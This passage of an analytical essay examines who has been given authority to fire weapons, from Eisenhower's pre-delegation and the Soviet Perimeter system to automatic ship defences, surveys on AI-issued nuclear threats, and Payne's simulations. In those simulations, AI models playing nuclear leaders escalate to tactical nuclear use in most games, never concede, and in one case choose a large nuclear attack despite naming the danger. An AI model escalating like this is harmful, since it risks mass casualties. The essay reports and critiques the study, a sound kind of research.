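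No country has launched a nuclear first strike. This supports Reiter's view that leaders are cautious, but it does not show that vulnerable weapons are harmless. Both superpowers spent heavily on making their weapons survivable, and that spending may partly explain the peace.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Frightened governments have been more willing to loosen their control over nuclear weapons than to use them first. In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On 22 May 1957 he authorised broader instructions for emergencies in which commanders had no time to consult him or could not reach him. Officials then spent more than two years working out the details. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*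 (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959.

Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes what they allowed. The commanders of the strategic bombers and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could respond with nuclear weapons to

- a nuclear attack on the United States;
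- missiles launched at the United States by a submarine;
- a major attack on large American forces abroad.

The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. But a non-nuclear attack on forces abroad could trigger it. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

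Eisenhower tried to keep the permission narrow. He said in 1958 that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. He reworded drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". According to the National Security Archive, he particularly wanted to keep his top commanders from passing this authority on to subordinates, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

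Some of the instructions were more cautious than launch on warning. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs' instructions to the bomber command, is still partly secret. One readable passage applies when a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", approved procedures have confirmed the attack, and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn bomber crews that they may be recalled before they reach their targets.

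Pre-delegation is the best evidence that fear of a surprise attack can make a government give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Peter Roman, a political scientist whom Burr cites, asked why civilian leaders would willingly accept the danger that delegation added. Burr answers that Eisenhower trusted his commanders and did not think Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

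The instructions suggest that Eisenhower also pre-delegated authority because a surprise attack could have killed him or cut his communications, leaving nobody to order retaliation. That danger did not depend on how quickly Soviet leaders made decisions. He dealt with it by choosing a few trusted people, and he had no interest in publicizing the arrangement. Only six or seven commanders were supposed to read the instructions, and their existence did not become public until the early 1980s. Because pre-delegation was kept secret, it could serve as a precaution but not as a threat to the Soviet Union.

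### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, relied more on machines to address the same danger. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had turned it on, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker only if it detected an explosion and had lost its link to the leadership.

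In most accounts, an order from the bunker would then launch rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, and the transmitters would send the firing signal to missiles across the country.

Former Soviet officers say that Perimeter relieved the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader who received a doubtful alarm could turn it on and wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader was dead. In this account, automation reduced what a leader lost by waiting, as a survivable force does.

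The argument is sound but incomplete. Perimeter could replace dead leaders but not missiles destroyed in their silos, so a leader who needed those missiles still had a reason to fire early. And if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, there was less pressure for Perimeter to relieve. The claim also comes largely from people who served in the Soviet missile forces, and no published record shows a Soviet leader using the system this way.

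Soviet designers reportedly considered and rejected a version of the system with no officers in the bunker, but outsiders cannot check this or find out how much real choice the officers had. The system seems to have entered service in the mid-1980s, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty.

Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, which fits the idea that it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders rather than frighten American ones. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise calls it a fundamentally defensive system.

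### Ships, drones and seconds

Navies have given machines far more control over firing. A ship's radar mounted 15 metres up can first detect a missile flying five metres above the sea when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives 84 seconds later, and at 800 it arrives in about half a minute. The crew may have to deal with several missiles at once. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at a missile without waiting for an order. Scharre's *Army of None* counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can work this way under human supervision.

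Mistakes have happened with the automatic mode both on and off. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode and never fired, and 37 sailors died. During the 1991 Gulf War, an automatic Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy. Some rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Despite these accidents and the Patriot shootings of 2003, armed forces have kept their automatic modes.

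Small attack drones have gained some autonomy because jamming cuts them off from their pilots, not because the pilots are too slow. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to steer the drones, so some drones are built to lock on to a target that the pilot has chosen and guide themselves over the last few hundred metres. Both armies also keep pilots in control of some drones by connecting them to a long fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

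In the 2026 war with Iran, the pressure came from the amount of work. Singer says American forces struck 10,000 targets in four weeks, with AI helping to sort the information. That is about 15 targets an hour, day and night. Officers can keep up with that pace by dividing the work among more people, but they may also be tempted to check less.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Time to decide | Cost of a mistake | Cost of waiting | Who decides |
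|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship's last defence** | Seconds | Usually ammunition, sometimes a friendly aircraft | Possibly the ship | A machine, with a supervisor |
| **Jammed attack drone** | Seconds | The wrong target | A missed target | A pilot chooses, a machine finishes |
| **Launch on warning** | Minutes | Nuclear war | Missiles in silos | The president |
| **Eisenhower's instructions** | Little, or no contact with the president | Nuclear war | Perhaps all retaliation | A few senior commanders |
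| **Perimeter** | After explosions and loss of contact | Nuclear war | Perhaps all retaliation | Officers in a bunker |

A shortage of time alone does not explain the pattern. Pentagon officials concluded in 1981 that a submarine attack could reach American headquarters before any launch procedure could be completed, yet the United States still did not give the launch decision to a machine.

The harm a mistake would do matters more. Suppose a ship has 300 people aboard, half of whom will die if an approaching object is a missile and the crew waits for an officer's order. Firing automatically would save them, but a mistaken shot would kill two friendly aviators. Automatic fire then saves lives on average if more than about one object in 76 is a missile, which is an easy standard to meet in a war zone.

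A nuclear launch has to meet a much higher standard than firing a ship's gun, because a mistake could kill millions. Retaliation, unlike the gun, may not save anybody. Its main value is in deterring an attack, and a government can get much of that value by appearing able to retaliate, without committing itself to a quick launch.

Vulnerability helps explain who received the authority. Officials gave the president faster ways to fire American missiles when the missiles were vulnerable, while both superpowers arranged for someone else to decide when their leaders were. The cases are too few to separate the three influences properly, but none of the nuclear cases shows a government giving up control because its rival's decisions had become faster.

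### Whether automated threats work better

A government might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable, much like Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people facing such a threat would react. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces.

The 800 British adults in the experiment, recruited in September 2023, first read a scenario in which Vladimir Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Half then read that he had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed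 that he had given the order.

When the warning included an explicit nuclear threat, whether Putin or an AI system would make the decision, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent. Support for ignoring it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read that the AI system would decide put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of the AI group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the Putin group.

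A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read both versions. Their results were different:

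| Average answer from the MPs | Putin decides | AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of an accidental launch | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. By another measure, MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, although they did not think the machine was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have thought that giving in to it would be easier to explain to voters.

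In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the study as finding that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The public did find the threats more credible, but the MPs, whose views are closer to those of the people who would have to decide, did not. The MPs also saw almost no extra risk of an accident, which is odd because the imagined system would launch on warning, with no officer like Petrov to doubt the sensors.

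The experiments measure how individuals respond to a threat on paper. In a real crisis, ministers would argue with each other, consult allies and wonder whether the machine was switched on, a doubt the scenario removed. The results also don't show that a Russian president would want such a machine. In the public samples, explicit nuclear threats made people more supportive of higher military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons, which suggests one reason not to build the machine.

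### AI models as nuclear leaders

Payne studied how AI models would behave if they made a leader's decisions. He used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A score of 125 meant nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 meant full strategic nuclear war. Occasionally, to imitate an accident,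 the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

All the games involved nuclear signalling. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice turned an extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

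Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. The deadline had its largest effect on GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |
| Record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

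Claude reached about the same level of aggression with and without a deadline, but its record fell from six wins and no losses without one to two wins and four losses with one. Its rivals were harder to predict under a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

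A deadline in these games meant that whoever was behind on the last turn would lose for good. It did not give the models less time to think, so the result doesn't show that haste makes AI aggressive. Their situation was more like that of a country whose position is about to collapse than that of a president with ten minutes to assess a warning. The deadlines also came with different stories about what was at stake, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He thinks the deadlines were responsible because each model behaved consistently across stories. This is plausible but not certain, since GPT-5.2 played only eight deadline games against other models.

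In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game of that scenario, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and reduced its aggression. But recognising the danger did not reliably lead to restraint. In a game about a rising power, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a large nuclear attack, on the grounds that backing down would invite challenges elsewhere.

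The games show that a model that seems cautious in one setting may not be cautious in another. This would matter to a government using such a model as an adviser, and it is a reason to test models under many conditions. The games are poor evidence about human leaders, because the models' only information about real crises came from text and their instructions gave them roles such as a risk-tolerant leader or a power that might not get another chance.

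Payne cites two other simulation studies. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

People in war games do not always hold back either. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2023 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, based on games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command system through its computers. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these groups launched a nuclear attack. These games are closer to Schelling's problem than a game with a deadline, because the temptation to strike came from a weakness in the other side's ability to retaliate. The players had relevant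 experience, but they knew nobody would die.
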